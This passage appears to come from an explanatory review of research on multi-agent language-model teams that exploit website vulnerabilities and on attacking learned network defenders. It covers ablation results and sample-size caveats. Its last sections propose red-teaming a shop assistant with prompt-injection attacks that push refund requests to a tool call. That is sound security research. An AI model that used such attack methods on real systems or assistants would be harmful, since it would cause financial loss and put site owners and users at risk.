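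The ablations are more informative about what the planner contributed. When a general-purpose agent replaced the specialists, the team's success within five attempts fell by half, to about the single agent's level. When the researchers kept the specialists but chose among them at random, success fell to a sixth of the full team's, or about one fault exploited. The team's success therefore depended on both the specialists and how they were chosen. MetaGPT, a general-purpose system of several agents, exploited nothing, so dividing the work isn't enough by itself.

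In the published example, the manager also passed on what the team had learned. Early specialists reached the site's administration page, and the manager told a later specialist to focus on it. That specialist then exploited a different type of fault. A single agent could use the same information, but Zhu and colleagues argue that long records and failed attempts made this hard for language models of the time. If so, models that handle long tasks better may gain less from a team.

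The exact rates are also unstable because the test is small. In the first version of the paper, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) reported 53% success within five attempts on a slightly different set of 15 faults. With so few faults, exploiting one more or one fewer changes the rate by about seven percentage points.

Most of the faults, though new to the attackers, were of familiar types. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between a class of vulnerability and a particular instance of it, and they built most of their specialists around well-known classes. Their system is therefore weaker evidence that a hierarchy can find a new kind of problem than that it can find more instances of known kinds.

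### What carries over to testing AI models

The defenders in CAGE-4 and Cyberwheel are learned systems, so attacking them partly tests AI models. H-MARL Expert's losses grew about sixfold when the attacker changed from the standard script to the hand-written one. A chat model that resists familiar jailbreaks could be just as fragile against unfamiliar ones.

But these studies measure disrupted hosts or lost points, not faults in the defender. A host can fail because the defender missed a warning, responded too slowly or was protecting something else. Each cause might need a different repair, but the stage log doesn't record which one applied. When an attacker stops at escalation, the log shows what that attacker couldn't do, which may reveal little about the defender. The websites in Zhu and colleagues' test had no learned defender, so their faults were ordinary software errors.

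Logging stages transfers more easily than the rankings do. ASPIRE already logs the stages of an injection attack. A tester could run a flat attacker and a hierarchical one on the shop's assistant and compare how far their attacks get. If the hierarchical attacker got more refund requests to the tool call but moved no more money, a success rate would not show the difference.

Simulated networks would also be a good place to try the repair test. Retraining a defender should take much less compute than retraining a large language model, since the part of KEEP that chooses actions has fewer than 500,000 parameters. But a researcher would need to train several copies. Rice and colleagues' three versions of KEEP differed by up to 127 points against the same attacker, so an attack that works on one repaired defender might fail on another by chance.
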